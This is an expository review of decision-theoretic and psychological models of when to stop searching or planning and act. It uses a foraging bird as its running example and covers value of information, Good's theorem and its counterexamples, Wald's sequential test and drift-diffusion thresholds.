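# When to stop looking and act: models of planning and information search in people and animals

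## The problem of when to stop looking and thinking

People and animals often gather information before they act. They look around, try things out, ask, and think ahead about where each action would lead. This tends to improve their choices, but it takes time and effort, so at some point acting becomes better than looking or thinking further. Decision theorists have asked where that point lies for an ideal agent (an agent is anything that chooses), while psychologists, biologists and neuroscientists have measured where real agents stop. Both groups are looking for a stopping rule, which determines whether the agent gathers more information or acts, given what it now believes.

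Suppose a bird has fed all morning at one bush, where the berries are dependable but running out. A hedge across a clearing, which the bird has not visited for a week, may be full of berries or bare. The bird can hop to a nearer branch and look at the hedge again. It can stay put and work out what follows from what it already knows, for instance that the bush will be empty by dusk and that reaching the hedge means crossing open ground where a hawk hunts. Or it can act, either by feeding at the bush or by crossing to the hedge. Looking and thinking both delay eating, but only looking can give the bird new information. Thinking works out what its existing knowledge implies, so it cannot by itself correct a mistaken belief about the hawk.

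There is some evidence that birds spend time gathering information. Krebs and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the great tit (Parus major)*, offered five captive great tits two kinds of prey, both made from mealworms, on a moving belt. When both kinds were scarce, the birds took either. When the more profitable kind came by more often, they ignored the other, however much of it passed. A model of efficient foraging predicts this change, but it predicts an abrupt switch, and the birds shifted gradually. Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds were spending time sampling to keep track of what was on offer. They proposed this after seeing the result, and birds that were merely bad at judging how often prey arrived might also shift gradually. Animals would have a reason to sample even if this explanation were wrong. *An experimental test of optimal sampling behaviour in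 Siberian jays (Perisoreus infaustus)* (2010), a master's thesis, points out that foraging models tend to assume perfect information, yet the world keeps changing, so an animal should use the best source it knows and also spend some effort checking the others.

### Choices, states and beliefs

For a single choice under uncertainty, the usual normative standard is expected utility. The utility U(o) of an outcome o is a number that measures how far the agent prefers it to the alternatives. The expected utility of an act A is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that the agent does A:

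EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should carry the umbrella. The bird also chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble. If the hedge is full with a probability of 0.4 and the utilities are the same, the bird should stay at its bush. This assumes that the bird can't look at the hedge before choosing. Information has value because it might improve the choice, as a glance would if it showed that the hedge was full.

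Expected utility theory is normative, meaning that it is about how people should choose. Economists have often also used it to describe how people do choose, but it makes many wrong predictions about that. Those failures do not settle whether people should follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on the theory's rivals, still describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Most formal work on stopping assumes the theory.

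The bird's decision is not a single choice, however. Where it flies now determines what it can do next. The standard model for choices in sequence is the Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build from four parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, with no further influence from the past. A policy is a complete rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy is the one that achieves the highest value V in each state, where

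V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the best available total of reward now and average value later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. One can read it as the chance that the whole enterprise survives each step, which for a small bird is a natural reading.

In this model the agent always knows what state it is in. The bird does not, since it cannot see how full the hedge is. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore replace the state with a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state the world might be in. After each action a and observation o, the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

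b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o given a and b)

The sum runs over the earlier states s, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The sum is the probability of s′ before the observation, O measures how well s′ fits the observation, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. A correctly computed belief state contains everything from the agent's past that is relevant to its choice, so the policy only needs to assign an action to each belief state.

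The best-known example in the paper is a game in which an agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. The agent gains 10 if it finds the reward and loses 100 if it meets the tiger. It can also listen, which loses it 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. It starts at even odds. After one growl from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door would bring 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. A second growl from the left raises the belief to about 0.97 and the average result to about +6.7. When the game goes on indefinitely, with later rewards discounted, the best policy is to listen until one side has two more growls than the other, then open the door on the other side. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent should wait for a lead of five.

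The model needs no separate stopping rule because its policy assigns "listen" to some belief states and "open" to others. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between actions that gather information and actions that change the world, because nearly everything an agent does has some of both effects. For example, the bird that crosses the clearing to feed also finds out what is in the hedge.

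### Planning and habit

The tiger model penalizes the agent for listening but not for thinking. Kaelbling and colleagues compute the policy before the agent takes its first step. People and animals have to plan while time passes, and the computation grows quickly as they look further ahead. If each step leads to two possibilities, there are more than a million paths to consider twenty steps ahead.

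One way to cope with this problem is not to look ahead at all. Researchers distinguish planning from habit. In planning, or model-based control, an agent uses an internal model of the world to work out the consequences of possible actions before choosing. In habit, or model-free control, it chooses using stored values learned from past rewards. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes planning as a search through a branching tree of future situations and habit as the recall of a single stored number for each action. Kool and colleagues (2018) write that planning can adapt to a new goal without relearning everything, but always takes more time and resources than looking up a stored value.

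An experiment on rats distinguishes planning from habit. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rats eat their fill beforehand or by pairing the pellets with illness, and test whether the rats still press when no pellets arrive. A rat that plans should stop, because it expects a pellet it no longer wants. A rat that acts from habit should continue, because its stored value for pressing was learned when it still wanted the pellets. Rats with moderate training press much less. Rats with extensive training keep pressing, although they remain sensitive to the change if their task offered two actions for two different foods.

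Daw and colleagues explain this pattern by supposing that the brain relies on whichever system's estimate of an action's value is currently less uncertain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so the brain relies on it early in training. But each further step of search adds error, so once experience is plentiful, the cached value is more reliable for actions several steps from the reward. This is an early but partial answer to the question of when to think, because it compares the accuracy of the two estimates and accounts for the time that planning takes only indirectly, through the errors that come from cutting the search short.

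### Planning as a kind of looking

Most decision experiments repeatedly ask the subject to choose among a few options presented at once. Hunt, Daw and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing planning and information search in naturalistic decision-making*, acknowledge that this approach has been fruitful but argue that it misses much of what mammals and birds do in the wild. Natural decisions unfold over time. The animal has to find its options, inspect some of them, and choose while considering what it will do afterwards.

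Before committing to a choice, an animal can search for information or plan. Both give up immediate reward to improve later choices, although search is observable and planning usually happens in the head. Hunt and colleagues' central proposal is therefore to treat planning as internal information search, in which the agent samples from its own past experience instead of from the world. Planning can produce new knowledge because it joins separate pieces of existing knowledge. A bird that has learned two stretches of a route on different days can work out where the whole route leads without having flown it.

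A researcher can record which card a person turns over or where a monkey moves its eyes, but can't watch a plan form in the same way. If search and planning work alike, as proposed, brain recordings made during overt search may reveal how covert planning works. However, two processes can solve the same kind of problem, and even obey the same mathematics, without sharing any mechanism. Hunt and colleagues also describe the parallels as still relatively unexamined.

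They also offer an evolutionary argument. All vertebrates seem to form habits, but good evidence of planning comes only from mammals and birds. Two of them simulated a prey animal fleeing a predator across a grid with obstacles. Planning helped the prey most where open and cluttered ground formed a patchy mix, as on land with some trees and long views. Primates and carnivores, which plan, also explore new objects more readily than reptiles do. This fits the idea that searching for information and planning are linked, but only loosely, because primates and reptiles differ in many other ways.

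The review brings together tree search, foraging theory, models of exploration and several accounts of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. It gives a common reason for stopping both information search and planning, which is that each has diminishing returns and keeps the animal from something else it could be doing. It does not offer one equation for when to stop, and according to the review, existing models do not predict information search and planning in a unified manner.

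### Two meanings of "naturalistic"

Hunt and colleagues use "naturalistic" mainly for experiments and models that include more of the complexity of real life. Wise, Emery and Radulescu (2024), in *Naturalistic reinforcement learning*, use it in much the same sense and place such work on a spectrum from simple repeated choices to unconstrained behaviour, with most studies in between. (Reinforcement learning is the theory of how agents learn which actions bring reward.) The maze task of Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, is a good example. Participants steer a figure through a maze on a screen, looking for an exit that is equally likely to be under any of the blacked-out tiles. Moving into line of sight of a room uncovers all of its tiles at once. Each look takes steps, so the player has to plan the order in which to look.

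An older research movement uses the same word for something else. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, dates the movement to 1989, when researchers who had been studying decisions in the field held their first conference. The US Army was already funding some of this work, and the Navy had become interested after one of its cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The researchers studied experienced fire commanders, nurses, pilots and nuclear plant operators, who had to decide under time pressure and with unclear goals. They deliberately avoided starting from a formal model of ideal choice. Klein counts any commitment to a course of action as a decision if plausible alternatives exist, even if the person never thinks of them. He reports that fire commanders mostly went with the first workable option.

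In the maze, the experimenters know the odds and the costs, so they can calculate the best route and say whether a player looked too much or too little. Nobody can do that calculation at a fire. But a student in front of a screen doesn't have twenty years of experience and isn't facing a burning building, and both differences may change how long people think.

### The general condition for stopping

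In the normative models, an agent should stop when no further course of looking or thinking is expected to improve its choice enough to justify the effort, the risk and the opportunity cost of time, meaning what the agent could have earned elsewhere while it looked or thought. If the bird would stay at its bush whatever it saw in the hedge, another look at the hedge is worth nothing to it, at least for this decision.

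The condition refers to a course of looking because the next look may be worthless alone but worthwhile as the first of several. Suppose the agent in the tiger game may also walk away, at no gain and no loss. After a single report, whatever it indicates, opening a door still loses on average, so an agent that considers only one more listen will walk away at once. After two reports that agree, opening a door gains on average, and two reports agree about three times in four, which is often enough to make listening twice worthwhile. An agent that judges each step as if it had to act immediately afterwards can therefore stop too early.

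This condition depends on what the agent expects, given its present beliefs, so a bird can stop at the right moment by this standard and still fly to a hedge that turns out to be bare. The condition also doesn't specify how an agent could tell that it has been met, since checking every possible course of thought would itself require thinking.

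## What information is worth before a choice

The bird from the previous section can illustrate how to calculate the value of a look. Its bush, patch A, yields 5 for certain. The hedge across the clearing, patch B, yields 10 with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 4, so a bird that has to choose now should take A. Suppose the bird can also look at B from where it sits. Each look is right 80% of the time, whether B is full or empty, and an error in one look doesn't change the chance of an error in the next.

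### Perfect and imperfect information

The most that any observation could be worth is the value of learning the truth. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) compares an agent who learns the true state s before choosing an act a with one who chooses now:

EVPI = Σ P(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σ P(s) U(a, s)

A bird that knew the state of B would get 10 when B was full and 5 when it was empty, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Choosing without knowing brings 5, so perfect information is worth 2.

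Real looks are fallible. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the same comparison for an observation with possible results e:

EVSI = Σ P(e) maxₐ Σ P(s given e) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σ P(s) U(a, s)

A look at B comes out good with a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. By Bayes' rule, a good look raises the probability that B is full to 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.73, and the bird should then take B for an average of 7.27. A bad look lowers the probability to about 0.14, and the bird should stay with A for 5. With one look, the bird therefore averages 0.44 × 7.27 + 0.56 × 5 = 6. That is 1 more than it would average without looking, so the look is worth 1, half as much as knowing for certain whether B is full.

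No search can be worth more than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), so an agent should stop if a single look costs more than that. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, build a practical rule on this limit. In one of their cases, a searcher reads down a ranked list looking for prior art, meaning earlier work that would invalidate a patent. The searcher continues as long as the chance that the next document is relevant, multiplied by the EVPI, exceeds the cost of reading it. In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, their rules generally achieved higher net utility than rules that aim to find a fixed share of the relevant documents. However, Fletcher and Stevenson wrongly treat that product as an upper limit on the next document's value. If the searcher would otherwise file the patent, both factors include the chance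 that prior art exists, so the product understates the value of reading on.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too soon

After a good first look, a second look could still change the bird's choice, because a bad result would bring the probability back to 0.4 and make A the better patch again. The second look is therefore worth about 0.36. After a bad first look, even a good second look would only bring the probability back to 0.4, where A is still the better patch, so the second look alone is worth nothing.

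A bird with a myopic rule values each look as if it had to act straight afterwards. It therefore gives up after a bad first look, however little each look reduces its payoff, much as the one-step agent walked away from the tiger game. But a good second look would put the bird back where it started, where another look is worth 1. So the bird could plan to look again and, if that look is good, look once more before choosing. The second look is good with probability 2/7, so the plan gains about 0.29 before subtracting anything for the looks themselves. It takes 1 + 2/7 looks on average, so it is worthwhile if each look reduces the payoff by less than about 0.22. Longer plans raise this limit slightly, to about 0.26.

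Hunt and colleagues gave diminishing returns as a common reason to stop both searching and planning. Returns eventually diminish in this example, since no number of looks is worth more than 2, but a look can add more than the one before it. If the bird had to fix the number of free looks in advance, one look would be worth 1, two 1.16 and three 1.48. The third look adds twice as much as the second because it breaks any tie between the first two.

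The myopic rule can make an agent stop looking too early, but never too late. An agent following the rule looks again only if it expects looking once more and then acting to be better overall than acting now, and in that case stopping would be a mistake.

### Working backwards

The exact method compares acting now with the best complete plan that begins with a look. Let b be the agent's present belief, c the cost of a look and bₑ the belief after result e. Then

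V(b) = max [ maxₐ Σ b(s) U(a, s), −c + Σ P(e given b) V(bₑ) ]

This is the value equation from the previous section, the Bellman equation, with belief states in place of states and no discounting. The first term in the brackets is the value of acting now, and the second is the value of looking once and behaving optimally from then on. The agent should stop looking when the first is at least as large as the second. V appears on both sides of the equation, and backward induction handles this by starting from the last possible look and working back to the present.

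Suppose the bird loses 0.2 with each look and can look at most three times. The table starts with the situations where only one look remains.

| Looks so far | Probability that B is full | Value of acting now | Value of looking | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good | 0.91 | 9.14 | 8.94 | Take B |
| One good, one bad | 0.40 | 5.00 | 5.80 | Look |
| Two bad | 0.04 | 5.00 | 4.80 | Take A |
| One good | 0.73 | 7.27 | 7.73 | Look |
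| One bad | 0.14 | 5.00 | 5.03 | Look |
| None | 0.40 | 5.00 | 6.02 | Look |

The lower rows depend on the upper ones. For example, if the bird looks again after one good look, it reaches "two good" with a probability of 0.64, which is worth 9.14, and "one good, one bad" with a probability of 0.36, which is worth 5.80. The probability-weighted average of these values, minus the penalty for looking, is 7.73, which is more than the 7.27 the bird would get from taking B at once.

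If the bird can look as often as it likes, with the same loss per look, it should continue until it has seen two more results of one kind than of the other. This is also the best policy in the tiger game, and here it earns the bird 6.12 on average. A myopic bird takes A as soon as it has seen one more bad result than good, and averages 6.04, only 0.08 less in this example.

Given what the bird gives up for each look, it should keep looking at probabilities from 0.14 to 0.73 and act once the probability reaches 0.04 or 0.91. The statistical tests in the next section have stopping points of the same form. The equation does not include what the bird has already given up, so having looked many times is not in itself a reason to stop or go on.

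The bird's calculation is short because it depends only on the number of good looks minus the number of bad ones. With more patches and more varied observations, there are soon too many belief states to work through in practice.

### Good's theorem

Before subtracting costs, every look in this example was worth zero or more. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally, under certain premises. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. Ayer pointed out that, on this view, a horse's chance of winning given a little evidence is just as correct as its chance given a lot, and asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. Good answered that better-informed choices have higher expected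 utility. Frank Ramsey had sketched the same result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

The theorem concerns an agent who can either choose an act now or make an observation first and then choose from the same acts. The observation is free and does not change the state of the world or the consequences of any act. The agent has a precise probability for each state. It knows in advance that it will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive results, revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule and choose the act with the highest expected utility. Under these premises, observing first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now, and a higher one unless some single act would be best whatever the result.

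For the proof, define

g(a, e) = Σ P(s) P(e given s) U(a, s)

The term g(a, e) is the part of act a's expected utility that comes from cases in which the result is e. An agent that chooses now must use the same act for all results, so the most it can expect is maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e). If it looks first, it can use the best act for each result and expect Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e). The second sum is at least as large as the first because, for each result, the best act does at least as well as any act fixed in advance.

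For the bird, A contributes 2.2 if the look is good and 2.8 if it is bad, while B contributes 3.2 and 0.8. A is the best single act, with a total of 5. Taking B after a good look and A after a bad one gives 3.2 + 2.8 = 6. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that sets taxes separately for each US state. The government can do at least as well this way as with one national rate, because it could always set the same rate everywhere.

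The guarantee holds on average, before the agent knows the result. With probability 0.12, the look wrongly suggests that the hedge is good, and the bird flies there and finds it empty. It would have had 5 without looking.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a second way to see the result, which goes back to Ramsey's note. If we plot the value of the best available act against the probability that B is full, the graph is flat at 5 up to a probability of one half and then climbs to 10, so it never bends downwards. A look changes the probability from 0.4 to either 0.73 or 0.14, and the average of these, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.4. On a graph of this shape, spreading the probability out around the same average can raise the average value but never lower it.

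This version of the argument works even if the agent learns no definite fact, as long as it trusts its coming change of belief. Trust here means that if the agent supposes it will later give a claim a probability of 0.7, its probability for the claim under that supposition is also 0.7. Skyrms therefore extends the theorem to vague impressions and to insights reached by thinking alone. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends it to evidence that only shifts the odds between hypotheses. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) proves a biological version, in which the expected reproductive value of information is never negative. That proof also relies on the later probabilities averaging out to the earlier ones.

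### When looking changes the situation

Skyrms uses an Abbott and Costello film to illustrate the premise that looking must not change the world. Costello has to keep a match dry, and he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check, which used it up. An observation can also make the outcome of an act worse. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography but could first read a summary that names the villain. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, reply to such cases that the knowledge isn't free, because it directly lowers the utility of an outcome.

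Other agents can undermine the guarantee too. Suppose that when the bird looks at B it alerts a rival, which then takes half of whatever the bird finds in either patch. The bird's average falls from 6 to 3, and it would have done better to stay at A without looking. The information is as good as before, but the rival reacted when the bird gathered it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning (2025)* credits Skyrms with the general condition, which is that the guarantee fails in games where an agent's acts change the probabilities of the states. The paper also shows that agents who refine their view of what they value can expect substantial benefits even in games of extreme conflict, although learning about one's values is different from learning about the world.

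An agent may refuse even free information if someone has predicted its choice. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a clear box that holds $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Evidential decision theory ranks each act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the person does it, so it favours taking only the opaque box. If the person is offered a free look inside the opaque box, and the predictor has allowed for the offer, then according to Skyrms a follower of evidential decision theory will refuse. They would take both boxes whatever they saw, and that would be evidence that the opaque box was empty.

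Skyrms argues that Good's theorem survives in causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about. Schwarz disagrees and offers a case that assumes the same theory. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and has put $1 in that box. A friend hands you a note that you think is 90% likely to name the box with the money. You can expect $1 if you leave the note unread, but only 90 cents if you read and follow it. You may not know beforehand which box you would take, so both boxes may look worth less than $1. Good's proof equates the value of choosing without the information with the value of the act that looks best, and Schwarz argues that this step fails here.

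### Whether the agent can trust what it learns

Good also assumes that the agent will use the evidence well and knows that it will. Skyrms uses Ulysses as an example of someone who does not regard a coming change of belief as learning. Ulysses expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, so he had good reason to keep himself from acting on that belief. An agent that expects to update its beliefs correctly but then choose the worst act has just as much reason not to look.

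Ahmed and Salow argue that even an agent without such faults can lose by looking. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the direction down to three neighbouring positions, with the true one in the middle. If the hand is at 53, the agent gives 52, 53 and 54 a probability of one third each. Two of the three are even, so the agent thinks the position is probably even when it is odd, and the reverse when it is even. The agent is offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, that cost 60 cents each and pay $1. Without a glance it declines both, since each has a one-half chance of winning. After a glance it thinks one of them has a two-thirds chance, buys it, and is certain to lose.

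The example relies on Ahmed and Salow's suggestion that a person may have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. Otherwise, the agent could work out the exact position from knowing which three it had been left with. If they are right, the possible results overlap, whereas Good requires the agent to learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive results. The example also depends on how evenly the glance spreads the agent's belief. If the two neighbouring positions each get no more than a quarter of the probability, no price for the bets makes the glance harmful. Whether perception ever works this way is disputed, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that it isn't obviously impossible.

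They suggest replacing Good's advice with a more basic principle, that people should make their acts depend on the true answer to a question whenever they can do so freely. Someone could follow this principle without learning anything, for instance by programming a computer to place whichever bet suits a fact that only the computer can detect. Looking is useful when it makes the act depend on the answer, and a glance at the clock does not do this.

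### Agents who avoid risk

Under expected utility theory, people can dislike gambles only because extra money matters less to them the more they have. Many people's preferences don't fit this. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses a version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, a lottery with 100 tickets. The first option pays $1,000 on every ticket. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. Many people choose the first. But if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the second. This combination of choices is inconsistent with expected utility theory, because tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options and so should not affect the choice.

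People with these preferences will sometimes want to avoid free information. If they learned that their ticket was one of the first eleven, the two choices would become identical, so in one of them they would abandon the option they now prefer.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which such preferences are rational. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For three outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃,

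risk-weighted utility = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂)

With r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(x) = x², Campbell-Moore and Salow's main example, improvements count for less and the worst case for more. A bird with this attitude that takes one free look will fly to B if the look is good and to A otherwise. Overall, it gets 0 with probability 0.12, 5 with probability 0.56, and 10 with probability 0.32. The risk-weighted utility is 0.88² × 5 + 0.32² × 5, or about 4.38, which is less than the 5 it gets from A without looking. So this bird should refuse a free look that is right 80% of the time. It should still accept perfect information, which would give it a risk-weighted utility of 5 + 0.4² × 5 = 5.8.

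Buchak's explanation, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), is that evidence can mislead, and that the chance of a better choice does not always outweigh that risk. One reply is that agents should carry out the plan that looked best at the start. A bird that can commit itself to choosing A whatever it sees loses nothing by looking, though Campbell-Moore and Salow call this a somewhat trivial way to save the theorem. Another reply is that someone who avoids free evidence will pay not to receive it, and that this is irrational. Ahmed and Salow list several answers, including that the person never really had the option of keeping both their money and their original choice.

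Buchak has also suggested that avoiding evidence may be sensible in practice but still a failing in someone who wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow disagree. They argue that if it is rational to weigh risks in this way when pursuing money, it is also rational when pursuing accuracy, and that someone who does so will sometimes do better to avoid evidence. They don't say whether people should accept this conclusion or deny that such risk avoidance is rational.

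### Agents without precise probabilities

When evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, many philosophers think a rational person may hold a set of probabilities instead. Bradley and Steele show how such a person can prefer not to receive free evidence. In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but how they are divided between the urns is unknown. A coin toss selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and a bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the toss, the probability of black is exactly one half, because any extra black marbles in one urn are missing from the other. The bet is therefore worth 1 on average.

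If the person learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black could then be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. A person who judges options by their lowest expected value would refuse the bet and get nothing. Foreseeing this, they would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

Bradley and Steele compare the person to a committee in which each member has precise probabilities. Good's theorem applies to each member individually, so each would want to learn about the urn if they could make the later choice themselves. But the committee will make that choice, and each member can foresee that it may choose an option they oppose.

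Bradley and Steele's solution is a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every probability in the set ranks some other option above it. Once the person knows the urn, the rule allows both betting and not betting. They prove that the rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence. It still allows them to, so Good's advice holds only in a weakened form.

### When there is always more to learn

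Accepting every free observation can be a bad policy, even when all of Good's premises hold for each one. Skyrms imagines an agent who can always get more free information and can put off the decision for any finite time. At each step the theorem seems to justify waiting, so the agent never acts. But the theorem only compares choosing now with choosing later, so it does not justify never choosing.

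Thinking can go round in circles in the same way. In another of Skyrms's examples, a demon who is good at predicting people has put money under whichever of two boxes she thinks the person won't choose. Leaning towards one box is therefore evidence that the money is under the other. Skyrms concludes that an agent has to compare a whole policy of deliberation with acting at once, and count the chance of never deciding as one of the policy's drawbacks. One remedy is to set a time limit, with a default choice for when it runs out.

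## Evidence thresholds and why they may fall with time

When each look reduced the bird's payoff by 0.2, its best policy was to keep looking until it had seen two more of one kind of result than of the other. The statistician Abraham Wald developed rules of this form during the Second World War so that inspectors could judge a batch of munitions without testing more of it than necessary. Psychologists later used the same idea to model how people and animals decide what they are seeing, and then how they choose what they want.

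### Wald's sequential test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides between two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂. After each observation e, the tester works out how much more probable e is under H₁ than under H₂, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and adds it to a running total:

total = Σ ln [ P(e given H₁) ÷ P(e given H₂) ]

The tester accepts H₁ if the total reaches an upper threshold, accepts H₂ if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise observes again. If the total starts at the logarithm of the prior odds, then by Bayes' rule it always equals the logarithm of the current odds, as *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* sets out. Each threshold then also sets how strongly the tester must believe a hypothesis before accepting it.

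Wald derived the thresholds from the error rates the tester will tolerate. If α is the chance of accepting H₁ when H₂ is true, and β is the chance of accepting H₂ when H₁ is true, then the upper threshold is ln[(1 − β) ÷ α] and the lower one is ln[β ÷ (1 − α)]. This is because, if the upper threshold is written as ln A, every run of observations that ends there is at least A times as probable under H₁ as under H₂. The chance of ending there is 1 − β under H₁ and α under H₂, so A is at most (1 − β) ÷ α, and it equals that if the total lands exactly on the threshold.

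Suppose the bird now thinks the hedge is as likely to be full as empty, and each look is still right 80% of the time. The total starts at 0. A good look adds ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39, and a bad look subtracts the same amount. If the bird will accept a 5% chance of either error, its thresholds are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about plus and minus 2.94. A lead of two moves the total only 2.77 from 0, so the bird stops when one kind of look outnumbers the other by three. As before, the number of looks it takes to reach that lead doesn't matter.

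Each look changes the total by a large amount, so the bird overshoots its threshold and is more accurate than it needs to be, with an error rate of about 1.5%. It takes just under five looks on average. A bird that fixed the number of looks in advance and went with the majority would need eleven looks to be at least as accurate.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes that the tester knows exactly how probable each observation is under each hypothesis, that one observation doesn't affect the next, that every observation takes the same time and effort, and that there is no deadline. The first assumption fails if mist makes the bird's looks uninformative and the bird doesn't know it. Waiting for a lead of three then takes nine looks on average, and the bird ends up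 98.5% confident in a choice that has only a 50% chance of being right.

### The drift-diffusion model

In a common experiment, a person or monkey watches a cloud of moving dots. Some of the dots move together to the left or right, and the rest jump about at random. The viewer reports the shared direction, usually by looking at one of two targets. Evidence arrives continuously, and the task is harder when a smaller fraction of the dots move together.

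The drift-diffusion model describes the viewer's running total x as it changes over each small interval dt:

dx = μ dt + σ dW

The drift μ is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct answer. The term dW is random noise, and σ measures how strong it is. The viewer answers when x reaches B or −B. Bornstein and Shvartsman (2015), in *Distinguishing between descriptive and rational approaches to collapsing decision bounds*, an unpublished comment, note that the simplest version of this model is mathematically equivalent to Wald's test. With even prior odds, it gives

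error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2μB/σ²))

mean decision time = (B ÷ μ) × tanh(μB/σ²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. Once the threshold is fairly high, raising it further adds time roughly in proportion, while the number of errors left to prevent shrinks exponentially. Very high thresholds therefore add too much time for the few extra errors they prevent.

Psychologists who fit the model to data usually let the drift and the starting point vary from trial to trial. According to Bornstein and Shvartsman, this extended version reproduces patterns in reaction times that the simple version misses, but it is no longer the optimal test.

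### The threshold that earns the most per minute

Wald's test begins with a tolerable error rate, and something has to determine what is tolerable. In a long series of trials with one unit of reward for each correct answer, a natural goal is to earn as much as possible per unit of time:

reward rate = (1 − error rate) ÷ (mean decision time + T)

T is the time in a trial that the viewer does not spend deciding, including the wait for the next trial. In this example, μ = 1, σ = 1 and T = 2 seconds.

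| Threshold B | Accuracy | Mean decision time (seconds) | Rewards per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 15.0 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.06 | 18.1 |
| 0.65 | 79% | 0.37 | 19.9 |
| 1.0 | 88% | 0.76 | 19.1 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 | 17.0 |

The best threshold is about 0.65. There, the gain in accuracy from raising it slightly equals the extra time multiplied by the reward rate, which is what the viewer could have earned in that time. (Animals that feed from one patch after another face the same charge for time.) Setting the derivative of the reward rate to zero gives the exact condition

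e^y + y = 1 + 2μ²T ÷ σ²

where y = 2μB ÷ σ² is the logarithm of the odds at the threshold. The left side grows with y, so there is only one solution. If T rises to 10 seconds, the best accuracy rises from 79% to 95%, because a wrong answer now wastes a long wait. If the dots carry no information at all, μ is 0 and so is y, and the viewer should guess at once.

### Why a long wait should lower the threshold

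In this calculation, the viewer knows how strong the evidence is and only has to find out which answer it favors. The running total of evidence then determines both the odds and what further watching is likely to show. How long the viewer took to reach that total doesn't matter. If answering is best at a given total after one second, it is also best at that total after ten, so the threshold should stay constant.

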